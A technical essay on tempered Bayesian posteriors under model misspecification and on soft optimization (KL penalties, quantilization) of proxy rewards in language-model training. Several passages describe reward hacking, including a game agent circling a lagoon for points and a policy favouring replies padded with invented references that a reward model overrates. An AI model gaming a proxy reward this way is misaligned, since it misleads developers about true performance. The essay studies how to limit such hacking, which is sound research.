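# Tempered and generalized Bayesian updating under misspecification, and the case for soft optimization of proxy rewards

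## Bayes' rule, wrong models and proxy rewards

In Bayesian inference, a statistician starts with a set of hypotheses and a probability for each, then shifts probability towards the hypotheses that made the data likely. This works very well when one of the hypotheses is true. Usually none of them is, so statisticians have developed modified rules. Tempered updating gives the data less than their full weight. Generalized updating replaces the usual measure of fit with another loss function.

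A similar formula appears in the training of AI systems. Developers fine-tune a language model to score highly on a reward, which is nearly always a proxy for what they want, and add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The best policy under this objective is proportional to the starting distribution multiplied by an exponential of the reward. The factor on the reward plays the same role in this formula as the statistician's weight on the data. This suggests that if giving the data less weight helps when the model is wrong, optimizing gently may also help when the reward is wrong.

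### Wrong models

Bayes' rule multiplies a prior by a likelihood. The prior is the probability of a hypothesis θ before the data arrive, and the likelihood p(y; θ) is the probability of the data y if θ is true. Their product, rescaled so that it sums to one over all hypotheses, is the posterior. Suppose a coin is either fair or lands heads 70% of the time, and each hypothesis has a prior probability of 0.5. Seven heads in ten tosses are 2.3 times as probable under the second hypothesis, so its posterior probability is 0.69.

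Now suppose that a clerk writes down every toss twice. The statistician reads fourteen heads in twenty tosses, treats the entries as independent, and arrives at 0.84. The model is now misspecified, which *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) defines as no parameter value in the model having generated the data. Both hypotheses assume independent entries, but the second entry for each toss only repeats the first.

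To say which wrong hypothesis is the least wrong, statisticians use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far a distribution q lies from a distribution p:

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) log [ q(x) / p(x) ]

The KL divergence is zero when q and p agree, positive otherwise, and infinite if q gives weight to something that p rules out. It is not symmetric. The pseudo-true parameter is the hypothesis with the smallest KL divergence from the true process to its predictions. Jewson explains that, under standard regularity conditions, the posterior of a misspecified model settles on this parameter, but its spread no longer matches the real uncertainty, and collecting more data generally does not help. If the clerk's coin does land heads 70% of the time, the pseudo-true hypothesis happens to be the right one and only the confidence is off. Other cases are worse. In *Embedded Agency*, a survey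 of the problems facing agents smaller than the world they reason about, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) note that when the truth lies outside the hypotheses, the posterior can oscillate forever, probabilities can be miscalibrated, and estimates of something as simple as a mean can be arbitrarily bad.

Unlike most real modelling errors, the clerk's can be corrected exactly. The duplicate entries doubled the log-likelihood, so raising the likelihood to the power 1/2 halves it and returns the posterior to 0.69. More generally, multiplying the prior by the likelihood raised to the power η, then renormalizing, gives the tempered posterior. The power η is called the learning rate, but it is unrelated to the gradient descent step size of the same name. At η = 1 the result is the ordinary Bayesian posterior, at η = 0 the data have no effect, and values in between give a more diffuse posterior than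 Bayes' rule does.

### Wrong rewards

Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy, the rule that gives each possible output its probability, to raise a numerical reward. The true reward is the value that the designers care about. It is often too expensive to measure at scale, so the system optimizes a proxy reward instead. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) give the example of a physician's review of a drafted clinical note, which developers replace with another language model's verdict. A policy can earn a high proxy reward but a low true reward. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) describe a boat-racing game in which the trained agent got a high score by circling a small lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly, but lost every race.

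*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking in terms of a proxy that correlates with the true reward under the starting policy but loses that correlation once reinforcement learning optimizes the proxy. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) calls a proxy hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward, and concludes that a proxy must meet very demanding standards to be unhackable. The paper leaves open whether a hackable proxy might still be safe under limited optimization.

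Limited optimization of this sort is called soft optimization. It means choosing from a distribution that favours high-scoring options without always taking the highest. The usual form starts from a reference policy, the distribution over outputs before optimization. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a reward model to predict which of two texts a person will prefer. They then fine-tune a language model to maximize the reward model's score minus β × KL(policy‖reference), where the KL coefficient β sets how strongly divergence from the reference is penalized.

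### One derivation, read twice

The tempered posterior and the KL penalty come out of the same minimization. Let p be a starting distribution over options x, let L(x) be a loss, and look for the distribution q that minimizes

Σ q(x) L(x) + (1/η) KL(q‖p)

The first term rewards weight on low-loss options and the second charges for leaving p. Writing out the divergence and taking 1/η outside turns the whole expression into

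(1/η) Σ q(x) log [ q(x) / ( p(x) exp(−ηL(x)) ) ]

The inner denominator need not sum to one. Call its sum Z, assume that Z is finite, and define t(x) = p(x) exp(−ηL(x)) / Z. The objective is then

(1/η) KL(q‖t) − (1/η) log Z

Z does not depend on q, and the divergence is zero only at q = t, so the unique minimizer is t, which is the starting distribution multiplied by exp(−η × loss) and renormalized. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives this proof for rewards, and Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, reaches the same answer with a Lagrange multiplier.

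In the statistical reading, the options are hypotheses, p is the prior and L is the negative log-likelihood. Then exp(−ηL) is the likelihood raised to the power η, and t is the tempered posterior. Jewson, following Bissiri and colleagues, treats the case η = 1 as a justification of Bayes' rule that does not require the model to be right. On this view, the posterior is the best compromise between fitting the data and staying close to the prior, provided one accepts log-likelihood as the measure of fit and KL divergence as the measure of closeness. Replacing the negative log-likelihood with another loss gives a generalized posterior.

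For the policy reading, let the options be outputs, p the reference policy and L the proxy reward with its sign reversed. Minimizing loss plus penalty is now maximizing expected reward minus β × KL, with β = 1/η. The solution is the tilted policy, the reference policy times exp(λ × proxy reward), renormalized, where λ = 1/β is the inverse temperature. (Letters vary: Fan writes β for the price of divergence, Dandapanthula and colleagues write β for its inverse.)

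| In the derivation | Bayesian updating | Optimizing a reward |
|---|---|---|
| option x | hypothesis | output |
| starting distribution p | prior | reference policy |
| loss L, sign reversed | log-likelihood | proxy reward |
| exponent | learning rate η | inverse temperature λ = 1/β |
| minimizer t | tempered posterior | tilted policy |
| exponent at 0 | prior | reference policy |
| exponent towards infinity | hypothesis with the highest likelihood | output with the highest proxy reward |
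| source of error | no hypothesis generated the data | the proxy differs from the true reward |

Every row of the table except the last is algebra. The last is an analogy that needs its own argument. The table also doesn't show that η has a natural reference point and λ does not. Log-likelihoods have a fixed scale, so η = 1 corresponds to ordinary Bayes, but the scale of a reward is arbitrary, and doubling every score while halving λ leaves the policy unchanged. The algebra also leaves out the difference between a posterior, which describes what someone believes, and a policy, which describes what a system does.

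Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, take the policy reading much further. They introduce a yes-or-no variable for whether an output is optimal and stipulate that the probability of a "yes" given output x is exp(r(x)), which requires rewards of zero or below. Conditioning the reference policy on a "yes" then gives the tilted policy at λ = 1, and they absorb any other λ into the reward. The construction is literal when the reward is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive, because the tilted policy is then the original language model conditioned on writing something inoffensive. For a reward with no such meaning, the likelihood is only a stipulation.

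Korbak and colleagues want the penalty mainly because, without it, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the top-scoring text. They stress that this collapse would happen, and would be unwelcome, even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. A later paper, *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), argues that the penalty only opposes the collapse and needs careful tuning. Korbak and colleagues do acknowledge, under limitations, that a reward model is always a proxy and that the Bayesian view so far offers little help in choosing hyperparameters. The best-known statement of the equivalence therefore gives no advice on how large λ should be when the reward is bad.

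### Three options

The table uses three options with starting weights 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 and scores 0, 2 and 5. At exponent 1, the products are 0.90, 0.09 × e² = 0.67 and 0.01 × e⁵ = 1.48. Dividing each product by their total gives the weights in the bottom row. The last two columns apply to the policy reading and assume true rewards of 0, 2 and −1.

| Exponent | First | Second | Third | Mean proxy reward | Mean true reward |
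|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| 0.2 | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.87 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.49 | 2.87 | −0.05 |

In the first reading, the options are hypotheses and the scores are their log-likelihoods relative to the first hypothesis. If the model is right, 0.49 is the correct degree of belief in the third hypothesis, even though its prior probability was low. If a clerk entered every observation twice, the scores should have been 0, 1 and 2.5, and the row for exponent 0.5 gives the correct beliefs.

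They can also be read as three replies that a language model might give to a question. The first is adequate and the second is better. The third is padded with invented references, and the reward model scores it far too highly. As the exponent grows, the mean proxy reward keeps rising, while the mean true reward rises a little and then falls below its starting point. Experiments on language models also show this overoptimization. Softer optimization helps here only because the reward model gives one rare reply, the third, the wrong score. If that reply's true reward were 5, the two columns would be identical, and cutting the exponent from 1 to 0.5 would lower the mean true reward by 2.00.

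*GARDO* (2025) shows that the odds between two outputs under the tilted policy are the reference odds times exp(λ × difference in proxy reward). The third reply starts at 1 to 90 against the first. At λ = 1, the tilt multiplies those odds by e⁵, about 148, which makes the third reply more likely than the first. At λ = 0.5 the factor is only 12, and the two become equally likely at λ = (log 90)/5, or about 0.90. Dandapanthula and colleagues study a similar toy model, in which bad outputs have total probability ε under the reference and the judge wrongly scores them γ higher than the good one. The bad outputs take more than half of the tilted policy once λ exceeds (1/γ) log((1−ε)/ε). The judge can still look accurate on outputs from the reference policy, where its mean squared error is only 0.009 when ε = 0.001 and γ = 2.

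The two readings differ in whether tempering can restore the right answer. An exponent of 0.5 does so for the clerk, but no positive exponent does for the three replies. The proxy ranks the reply with invented references above the good reply, so any λ above zero raises its odds against both alternatives. A smaller λ limits the damage but also gives up part of the second reply's gain.

### Quantilization

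A quantilizer, proposed in 2015 by Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is a non-exponential form of soft optimization. It ranks the options by score, keeps the top fraction q of the reference distribution, and draws from what remains in proportion to the reference weights. When the reference is human behaviour, MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes the result as a compromise between a human and a maximizer. In the example with q = 0.1, the top tenth consists of the third reply's 0.01 and the second reply's 0.09, so the quantilizer picks the third reply with probability 0.10, the second with probability 0.90, and never the first.

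Quantilization is attractive because it makes no option more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the reference, a property stated in Carey's (2019) *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* If the harm that the proxy misses is never negative, the expected harm from a 0.1-quantilizer is at most ten times that from the reference. Taylor showed that quantilization does best among the strategies that respect such a limit. The quantilizer also depends only on how the scores are ranked, so raising the third score from 5 to 500 does not change it, whereas the tilted policy, even at λ = 0.2, then puts nearly all its probability on the third reply. A tilted policy also has a cap, exp(λ × the range of the scores), but this helps little when a proxy error can be huge.

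Everitt and colleagues bound the loss of a related agent that picks at random among all states whose observed reward meets a threshold. They assume the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that high-reward states are plentiful. If at most one state in a thousand has a corrupt reward, the agent loses at most about 0.06 per step on a scale from 0 to 1, while maximizing agents can lose nearly everything.

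Quantilization also has a Bayesian reading. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* points out that conditioning a generative model is a natural way to build a quantilizer, which amounts to assigning a likelihood of 1 to outputs in the top fraction and 0 to the rest. The post also gives a reason to doubt that this offers much advantage, since a quantilizer is more dangerous than its generative model to the extent that it is more powerful. Carey found that quantilizers beat reinforcement learning on true performance in three simulated control tasks and games, but a quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation of the human demonstrations in only one, a hopping robot at q = 0.01. The quantilizer guarantee also assumes a limit on how far the proxy can underrate an option. If the proxy can instead underrate options without limit but overrate them only by a bounded amount, imitation or outright maximization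 has the better worst case.

These methods all depend on the reference distribution. Demski and Garrabrant ask where a trusted distribution would come from, and warn that adjusting q seems to improve performance until the system fails, possibly suddenly. For the KL penalty, *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) shows that if the reference is itself a Bayesian imitation of a trusted policy, staying close to the reference does not guarantee staying close to the trusted policy.

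### Where the exponent sits

Not all papers apply "temperature" to the same part of Bayes' rule. A tempered posterior raises only the likelihood to a power, while a cold posterior raises both the prior and the likelihood to the power 1/T, with T below 1. In the three-option example, squaring the likelihood alone gives (0.00, 0.02, 0.97), while squaring the whole posterior gives (0.23, 0.13, 0.64), because the squared prior favours the first option more strongly. The difference is smaller with a Gaussian prior. *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks* (2020) notes that raising such a prior to a power only changes its variance, so a cold posterior is a tempered posterior with a rescaled prior.

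In the policy, λ multiplies the reward and leaves the reference unchanged. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) gives the reference its own exponent α, so that the policy is proportional to reference^α × exp(λ × proxy reward). Lowering λ with α held at 1 moves the policy back towards the reference. Lowering both together moves it towards the uniform distribution, which can be much worse. In the example, halving λ alone gives (0.71, 0.19, 0.10), while halving both gives (0.32, 0.27, 0.41), so the fabricated references keep most of their probability. Extra randomness alone therefore doesn't protect against bad outputs. The protection comes from the reference policy, where it gives those outputs low probability.

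### The argument from tempering

The case for carrying the statistical lesson over to proxy rewards has four premises.

1. The tempered posterior and the tilted policy have the same formula, with λ in the place of η.
2. When no hypothesis in a model is true, an η below 1 often gives better results than η = 1.
3. The reason why a smaller η helps there also holds when a reward is only a proxy.
4. It is possible to find the right value of the exponent, or at least a good one.

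A system should therefore optimize a proxy reward at a lower inverse temperature than it would use for a reward its designers trust.

The derivation establishes the first premise. The second is a statistical claim, qualified by "often" because, although the clerk's case is straightforward, some wrong models need other fixes, and deep networks frequently seem to do better with a sharper posterior.

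The third premise is the most doubtful. The clerk overcounts evidence that points the right way, whereas the reward model in the example makes a large mistake about something rare. Demski and Garrabrant do connect the two in discussing Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its goal once someone optimizes it. They observe that in the law's mildest form, where the proxy is the goal plus noise, a Bayesian estimate of the goal removes the predictable disappointment. But it makes sense to trust that estimate only if the truth is among the hypotheses, so a wrong model undermines the standard Bayesian defence against a wrong proxy. The two problems are therefore related, but whether they share a remedy remains open.

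As for the fourth, a statistician can check η against data, but whoever sets λ needs some access to the true reward, whose scarcity was the reason for using a proxy. This difficulty can sometimes be overcome. Wang and colleagues tune their exponents on a small set of calibration examples with known true rewards.

Developers already act on something like this conclusion. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the KL penalty the most common way to keep a policy where a learned reward is accurate, but adds that the penalty limits how much the policy can learn. Because of this limit, some researchers work on the reward instead. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) presents a reward model trained not to overrate unfamiliar outputs, so that the policy can move further from the reference without hacking the reward.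 Dandapanthula and colleagues use a small number of expert labels on the outputs that optimization is likely to favour. Even if a lower λ is the right response to a proxy that nobody can improve, improving the proxy could be much better where that is possible.

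## How a wrong model misleads Bayesian updating and a smaller exponent repairs it

The clerk's double entries distorted only the posterior's confidence. With other wrong models, Bayes' rule can put most of the probability on hypotheses that predict badly, even when the model also contains a good hypothesis with substantial prior probability. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2017) constructed a regression problem where this happens and corrected the failure with a smaller learning rate.

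### A regression with points that are too easy

Linear regression predicts a number Y from other numbers X₁, X₂, ..., called covariates. Under each hypothesis, Y is a weighted sum of the covariates plus Gaussian noise with the same variance σ² everywhere. Grünwald and van Ommen used a nested series of such models. The smallest has no covariates, and each later model adds the next covariate, up to 50 in one version of the experiment and 100 in another. The prior covered the whole series, with more weight on the small models.

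For each data point they tossed a fair coin. On tails, they drew the covariates from a standard normal distribution and set Y to 0.1 × (X₁ + X₂ + X₃ + X₄) plus noise with variance 1/20. On heads, they set Y and every covariate to zero. About half of the points therefore have no noise and lie exactly on the true regression function. The model's only error is its assumption that the noise has the same variance at every point.

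The model still contains a good hypothesis, called the pseudo-true parameter. It has weights of 0.1 on the first four covariates and a noise variance of 1/40, the average of 0 and 1/20. This hypothesis gives the correct mean of Y for every X, and no other hypothesis in the model has a lower squared error. Its variance also equals the average squared error of its predictions. As a control, Grünwald and van Ommen gave every point a noise variance of 1/40, which makes the model correct without changing the average noise.

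They averaged the results over 30 runs. In the control, standard Bayes did very well on squared error, on finding the four-covariate model and on estimating its own accuracy, and equally well with 50 and 100 covariates. With the unequal noise, it did badly on all three. Grünwald and van Ommen report in *Supplementary material of “Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models”* that with 50 covariates, the squared error, averaged over time, was about three times that of the pseudo-true parameter until the sample reached 100 points. As data came in, the posterior moved to models with more and more covariates. It was also overconfident, with a larger squared error than its predictive distribution implied. Standard Bayes recovered at large sample sizes, but it needed much more data with 100 covariates than with 50.

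None of these problems was serious with the tempered posterior. Grünwald and van Ommen set its learning rate with SafeBayes, an algorithm that tests candidate rates by predicting each data point from the earlier ones. The selected rates were consistently below 1. The tempered posterior quickly found the four-covariate model. It needed about twice as many points as in the control to reach the same squared error, as expected when half the points carry almost no information. In the control, it did slightly worse than standard Bayes.

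In a variant with a single input between −1 and 1, the covariates are polynomials of that input up to degree 50, and the true regression function is zero everywhere. Given 100 points, about half of them at (0, 0) and the rest noisy, standard Bayes fitted a curve that swung well away from zero. The tempered posterior, with a learning rate of about 0.4, stayed close to zero. Standard Bayes also stayed close when Grünwald and van Ommen trained it on the noisy points alone, so adding about fifty perfectly accurate observations had made its fit worse.

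### How a mixture of bad hypotheses can win

The explanation starts from log-loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability (or density) that a prediction gave to what actually happened. A hypothesis's average log-loss is its KL divergence from the truth plus a constant, so the pseudo-true parameter has the lowest average log-loss of any single hypothesis. For a single regression hypothesis, the average is

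(squared error) / (2σ²) + ½ log(2πσ²)

For any given σ², a lower log-loss therefore means a lower squared error.

Bayesian predictions, however, come from the predictive distribution, which averages every hypothesis's prediction, weighted by its posterior probability. A theorem by the statistician Andrew Barron guarantees that this distribution does nearly as well in log-loss as the pseudo-true parameter, even when the model is wrong. In the experiment, its expected total excess log-loss after n points is at most about 3 log n. This seems to contradict the experiment's result that the same method had three times the optimal squared error.

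A mixture of hypotheses usually isn't itself one of the hypotheses, so the formula above doesn't apply to it. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, a longer early version of the paper, use a model with only two hypotheses, under which a coin lands heads 20% or 80% of the time. Suppose the real figure is 60%. The 80% hypothesis has an average log-loss of 0.78 and the 20% hypothesis has 1.05. A mixture with weight 2/3 on the 80% hypothesis and 1/3 on the 20% hypothesis predicts heads with the correct probability of 0.6 and has a log-loss of 0.67, so including the worse hypothesis improves the prediction.

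Similarly, in the regression, the best possible log-loss requires a small predictive variance at X = 0, where there is no noise, and a large one elsewhere. No single hypothesis has this shape, but a mixture can. At X = 0 the covariate weights have no effect, so hypotheses with different weights make nearly the same prediction. Away from zero their predictions differ, which widens the mixture's predictive distribution. A posterior spread over many hypotheses with a small σ² and different weights therefore imitates the unequal noise.

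As an invented example, suppose the mixture's predictive variance is 1/400 at the easy points and 1/40 at the noisy ones, where its predicted mean is also off by 0.2. Its log-loss is then lower than the pseudo-true parameter's by ½ log 10 = 1.15 at each easy point and higher by 0.80 at each noisy one. On average, its log-loss is about 0.18 lower, but its squared error is 0.045 instead of 0.025.

This also suggests why the posterior moves to large models. A small σ² gives a very high likelihood at the easy points, but the benefit is lost unless the fitted function also passes close to the noisy points, which extra covariates make possible. A function with 50 adjustable weights can pass through about 50 noisy points, roughly as many as a sample of 100 contains. That is probably why the problem eases at around 100 points in the smaller version and lasts longer in the larger one.

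Grünwald and van Ommen call the effect hypercompression, because log-loss measures the length of the code needed to store the data, and the mixture compresses the data better than the best hypothesis in the model. In a single simulated run, they found that the mixture's cumulative log-loss stayed below that of the pseudo-true parameter until about 100 points. If the model and prior were right, such a large lead would be almost impossible. Under any hypothesis f_θ, the ratio of the mixture's probability for the data to f_θ's has an expected value of at most 1, so by Markov's inequality the chance that the mixture leads f_θ by K units of log-loss is at most e^−K. At about 90 points, Grünwald and van Ommen put the probability of the observed lead at less than e^−30, or about one in ten trillion.

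They also scored a different way of predicting, which amounts to drawing one hypothesis at random from the posterior and using it alone. Its log-loss was terrible until about 100 data points. So the individual hypotheses with high posterior probability were bad, and only their average predicted well.

### Harmful and harmless misspecification

Grünwald and van Ommen call misspecification bad when some mixture of the hypotheses is closer to the truth, in KL divergence, than the best single hypothesis, and benign otherwise. Suppose the data points are independent draws from one distribution and the prior puts enough probability near the pseudo-true parameter. Then the posterior can fail to concentrate there only if the misspecification is bad.

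A convex model, one that already contains every mixture of its members, is safe because its best mixture is also its best member, so hypercompression cannot occur. Adding every heads probability between 20% and 80% would make the two-coin model convex. Making a regression model convex is much harder. Its set of possible weights is convex, but its set of densities is not, because averaging two bell curves with different centres can produce a curve with two humps. Grünwald and van Ommen point out that a convex version would have to allow noise made of arbitrarily many Gaussian components, which they consider impractical.

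A model that is wrong and non-convex can still be harmless. If the coin lands heads 90% of the time, no mixture of the 20% and 80% hypotheses predicts better than the 80% hypothesis alone.

Bad misspecification also doesn't guarantee a disaster. When the coin lands heads 60% of the time, standard Bayes eventually settles on the 80% hypothesis, but more slowly than if that hypothesis were true. After 50 tosses, the worse hypothesis is level or ahead about one time in ten. If the coin really landed heads 80% of the time, this would happen less than once in ten thousand. With two hypotheses, only one bad hypothesis can pull ahead by chance, whereas a large regression model contains an enormous number of them.

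### The central condition

How small does the learning rate have to be? The answer comes from comparing each hypothesis f_θ with the pseudo-true one, f_θ̃. The central condition at learning rate η requires that, for every θ in the model,

E[ (f_θ / f_θ̃)^η ] ≤ 1

where the average is over data from the true process. The largest η that satisfies this is the critical learning rate. By Markov's inequality again, the condition limits how often a bad hypothesis can look good. The chance that f_θ beats f_θ̃ by K/η units of log-likelihood is at most e^−K, and for independent data this holds at every sample size.

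At η = 1, the condition holds exactly when the misspecification is benign. Mixing a small share t of another hypothesis θ into the pseudo-true hypothesis changes the average log-loss by about t × (1 − E[f_θ / f_θ̃]). If the expectation is above 1, the mixture has a lower average log-loss than the pseudo-true hypothesis, so the misspecification is not benign. If the expectation is at most 1 for every θ, Jensen's inequality rules out any better mixture. A convex model contains all mixtures of its hypotheses, so it always satisfies the condition at η = 1. A correct model does too, because f_θ̃ is then the true density and the expectation is the total probability under f_θ.

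When the condition fails at η = 1, a smaller exponent can restore it. The expectation is 1 at η = 0, and as η increases it initially falls at a rate equal to the extra log-loss of θ. So as long as the expectation is finite, a small enough η works for any one inferior hypothesis, but it is harder to find a single η that works for all of them.

Grünwald and van Ommen use the condition to give tempering a new interpretation. Let f* be the true density and define, for each θ, a modified hypothesis

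g_θ = f* × (f_θ / f_θ̃)^η

If η is at or below the critical rate, each g_θ has a total probability of at most 1. Any shortfall can be assigned to an extra outcome that never occurs, so the g_θ form a legitimate model. This model contains the true distribution f*, because the ratio is 1 at the pseudo-true parameter and so g_θ̃ equals f*. Ordinary Bayes' rule applied to this model gives a posterior proportional to the prior times f_θ^η, because the factors f* and f_θ̃^η are the same for every θ and cancel. This is the tempered posterior for the original model. Tempering at or below the critical rate is therefore ordinary updating on a model that contains the truth, and the usual consistency theorems apply.

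In the coin example, where the true heads probability is 0.6, the condition compares the 20% hypothesis with the 80% one and requires 0.6 × 4^−η + 0.4 × 4^η ≤ 1. This holds until 4^η = 1.5, which gives a critical rate of 0.29. At that rate, the modified hypotheses assign heads probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Tempering the choice between 80% and 20% is therefore the same as ordinary updating on a choice between 60% and 40%, which includes the true probability. After 60 heads in 100 tosses, standard Bayes gives odds of 4²⁰, or about a trillion to one, for the 80% hypothesis over the 20% one. The tempered odds are 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300 to one.

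| True probability of heads | Best single hypothesis | Does a mixture do better? | Critical learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 80% | yes | 0.29 |
| 0.7 | 80% | yes | 0.61 |
| 0.8 | 80% | no | 1 |
| 0.9 | 80% | no | 1.58 |

In the last row, the critical rate is above 1, so the data could safely get more than their usual weight. A smaller exponent is the right correction only when the hypotheses make the data look more informative than they are.

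The modified model is a tool for proofs, because constructing it requires knowing f*, which inference is meant to find. The critical rate also depends on the unknown truth, so a statistician has to estimate a suitable η from data.

### Noise with the wrong variance

The critical rate has a particularly simple form when a model gets the amount of noise wrong. Suppose the hypotheses are Gaussian distributions with variance 1 and different means, while the data come from a Gaussian with mean m and variance s². The pseudo-true hypothesis has mean m. For a hypothesis whose mean is off by d, the log-likelihood ratio at an observation y is

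d(y − m) − d²/2

Multiplying by η, exponentiating and averaging over y gives

exp( ½ η d² (η s² − 1) )

This is at most 1 exactly when η ≤ 1/s². If the true variance is 4, the critical rate is 0.25. Each observation then has four times the variance the model assumes and should count for a quarter as much. At η = 1/s² the modified hypotheses are Gaussians with the correct variance s², so the tempered posterior is the same as the standard posterior under the correct variance. If the true variance is 1/4, the critical rate is 4.

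de Heide, Kirichenko and colleagues (2020), in *Safe-Bayesian Generalized Linear Regression*, prove a more general version of this result. For a Gaussian model, the critical rate is the assumed variance divided by the true variance. In other one-parameter exponential families, such as the Poisson distributions, the same ratio is an upper limit, and close to the pseudo-true parameter it is the exact boundary.

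The formula also helps explain the regression experiment. Among hypotheses with the pseudo-true variance of 1/40, the critical rate for errors in the covariate weights is 1/2, because the real variance at the noisy points is twice the assumed one. By a second-order expansion of the central condition, small errors in the assumed variance lower the critical rate to 0.4. This is close to the rate that SafeBayes selected in the polynomial variant, although the agreement could be luck. Strictly, the condition holds for some positive η only if the model keeps σ² away from zero, because a hypothesis with almost no noise can give the easy points an arbitrarily high density. Grünwald and van Ommen note that the theory still holds, with modifications, when the critical rate is zero.

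### What the theorems guarantee

*Fast Rates for General Unbounded Loss Functions* (Grünwald and Mehta, 2016) gives the general concentration result. If the central condition holds at some rate, then at any smaller positive η the tempered posterior concentrates around the best hypothesis in the model. The paper bounds the distance from that hypothesis by a constant times a complexity term, which is the posterior's average excess loss per observation plus its KL divergence from the prior divided by ηn.

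The two factors change in opposite directions as η varies. The constant is at most 1 up to half the critical rate, but grows without limit as η approaches that rate. The complexity term can only grow as η gets smaller, because the data then count for less. The best rate is therefore somewhat below the critical one, and a rate that is too small means more data are needed. The bound also uses an unfamiliar distance, a version of the Hellinger distance adapted to wrong models. To turn it into a bound on excess loss, Grünwald and Mehta need a further condition. If a hypothesis is worse on average, the difference must show up reasonably often, and not only through enormous losses on very rare occasions.

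De Heide and colleagues checked when the central condition holds for generalized linear models, a family that includes linear and logistic regression. It holds at some positive rate η if the model contains the true regression function, the parameters and covariates are bounded, and extreme values of Y are exponentially rare. The model can otherwise be badly wrong about the noise. Under heavy-tailed noise, the condition can fail at every positive η, leaving only weaker guarantees. They suspect that the requirement on the regression function is stronger than necessary.

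A good prior doesn't reliably prevent this failure. Standard Bayes had succeeded in the original experiment with a lasso prior, which favours small weights, but De Heide and colleagues made it fail again by switching the covariates to sines and cosines. With 50 data points, standard Bayes fitted the noise, while a learning rate of η = 0.25 gave excellent results. At that rate, the predictive variance was also nearly constant, as it is for the hypotheses in the model, so the mixture no longer reproduced the unequal noise. In a similar logistic regression experiment, η = 0.125 clearly beat η = 1.

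Tempering acts here by changing the balance between likelihood and prior. In the two-coin model with equal priors, no positive η changes which hypothesis has the higher posterior probability. In the regression, a smaller η lets the prior pull the unnecessary weights back towards zero, which moves the centre of the posterior. Grünwald and van Ommen observe that, in a regression with a fixed number of covariates, the tempered posterior is more spread out than the standard one but has a much better centre. If the prior gives too little probability to the neighbourhood of the pseudo-true parameter, no value of η helps.

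### Objections

Grünwald and van Ommen call their example "admittedly very 'evilly chosen'", and real data rarely include dozens of identical, noiseless points. But the failure persists, on a smaller scale, when the easy points have a little noise, and it also appears with several other priors and kinds of covariates. Common model selection methods, including the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria and several forms of cross-validation, also had severe problems with these data. One widely recommended prior, however, worked well when 50% of the points were easy, though it failed when the share rose slightly. Standard Bayes also worked with σ² fixed well above the pseudo-true value.

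Tempering helped much less on real data than in the simulations. When De Heide and colleagues predicted daily maximum temperatures at Seattle's airport, a tempered Bayesian lasso had a mean squared error of 6.04, against 6.16 for the standard version, a reduction of about 2%. For nitrogen dioxide levels in London, the errors were 1142 and 1201, a reduction of about 5%. The simulations show that standard Bayes can fail badly in an ordinary model, but two real data sets are too few to show how often it does. The simulations also don't prove that the failure would persist with unlimited data when there are infinitely many covariates, though Grünwald and van Ommen think they strongly suggest it. The only proof of permanent failure they cite, by Grünwald and Langford, concerns a more artificial classification problem.

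A Bayesian could also reply that nothing went wrong, because the predictive distribution was excellent by log-loss, the measure that Bayes' rule is built around. Grünwald and van Ommen agree, and recommend η = 1 to anyone who only wants good log-loss, for instance to compress data or bet on a sequence of outcomes. They argue for tempering when someone wants something else from the posterior, such as accurate point predictions, a reliable estimate of the predictions' error, or knowledge of which hypotheses are good. The benefit of a smaller exponent therefore depends on the purpose of the inference as well as on the model's faults.

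The most practical objection to tempering is that the statistician should fix the model instead. Here, letting the noise variance depend on X would remove the fault. Grünwald and van Ommen accept this when the aim is to understand the data, and suggest treating a selected learning rate far below 1 as a warning that the model needs work. But they argue that people often use models that are obviously wrong but still adequate for a task. Spam filters and topic models, for example, treat the words of a text as independent. In such cases a better model may be out of reach, and tempering at least finds the best hypothesis in the existing one. This defence is reasonable but limited, because even a perfect η can't improve that hypothesis's predictions.

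## Choosing the learning rate from data

Because the critical learning rate depends on the unknown true distribution, several methods estimate a suitable η from the data. They mostly agree when the model is nearly right, but they can give very different values when it is badly misspecified, because each is designed to give the posterior a different property.

### SafeBayes

*The Safe Bayesian* (Grünwald, 2012) introduced the algorithm that chose the small learning rates in the regression experiment. The algorithm scores each candidate rate by how well updating at that rate would have predicted each data point from the earlier ones.

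1. Take a grid of candidate rates. Grünwald and van Ommen used 25 values: 1, 2^(−1/3), 2^(−2/3) and so on down to 2^(−8), or about 0.004.
2. For each η, go through the data in order. Before each point, compute the tempered posterior from the earlier points.
3. Calculate the log-loss to expect on the new point when a single hypothesis, drawn at random from that posterior, makes the prediction.
4. Add up these losses over all the points and keep the η with the smallest total.

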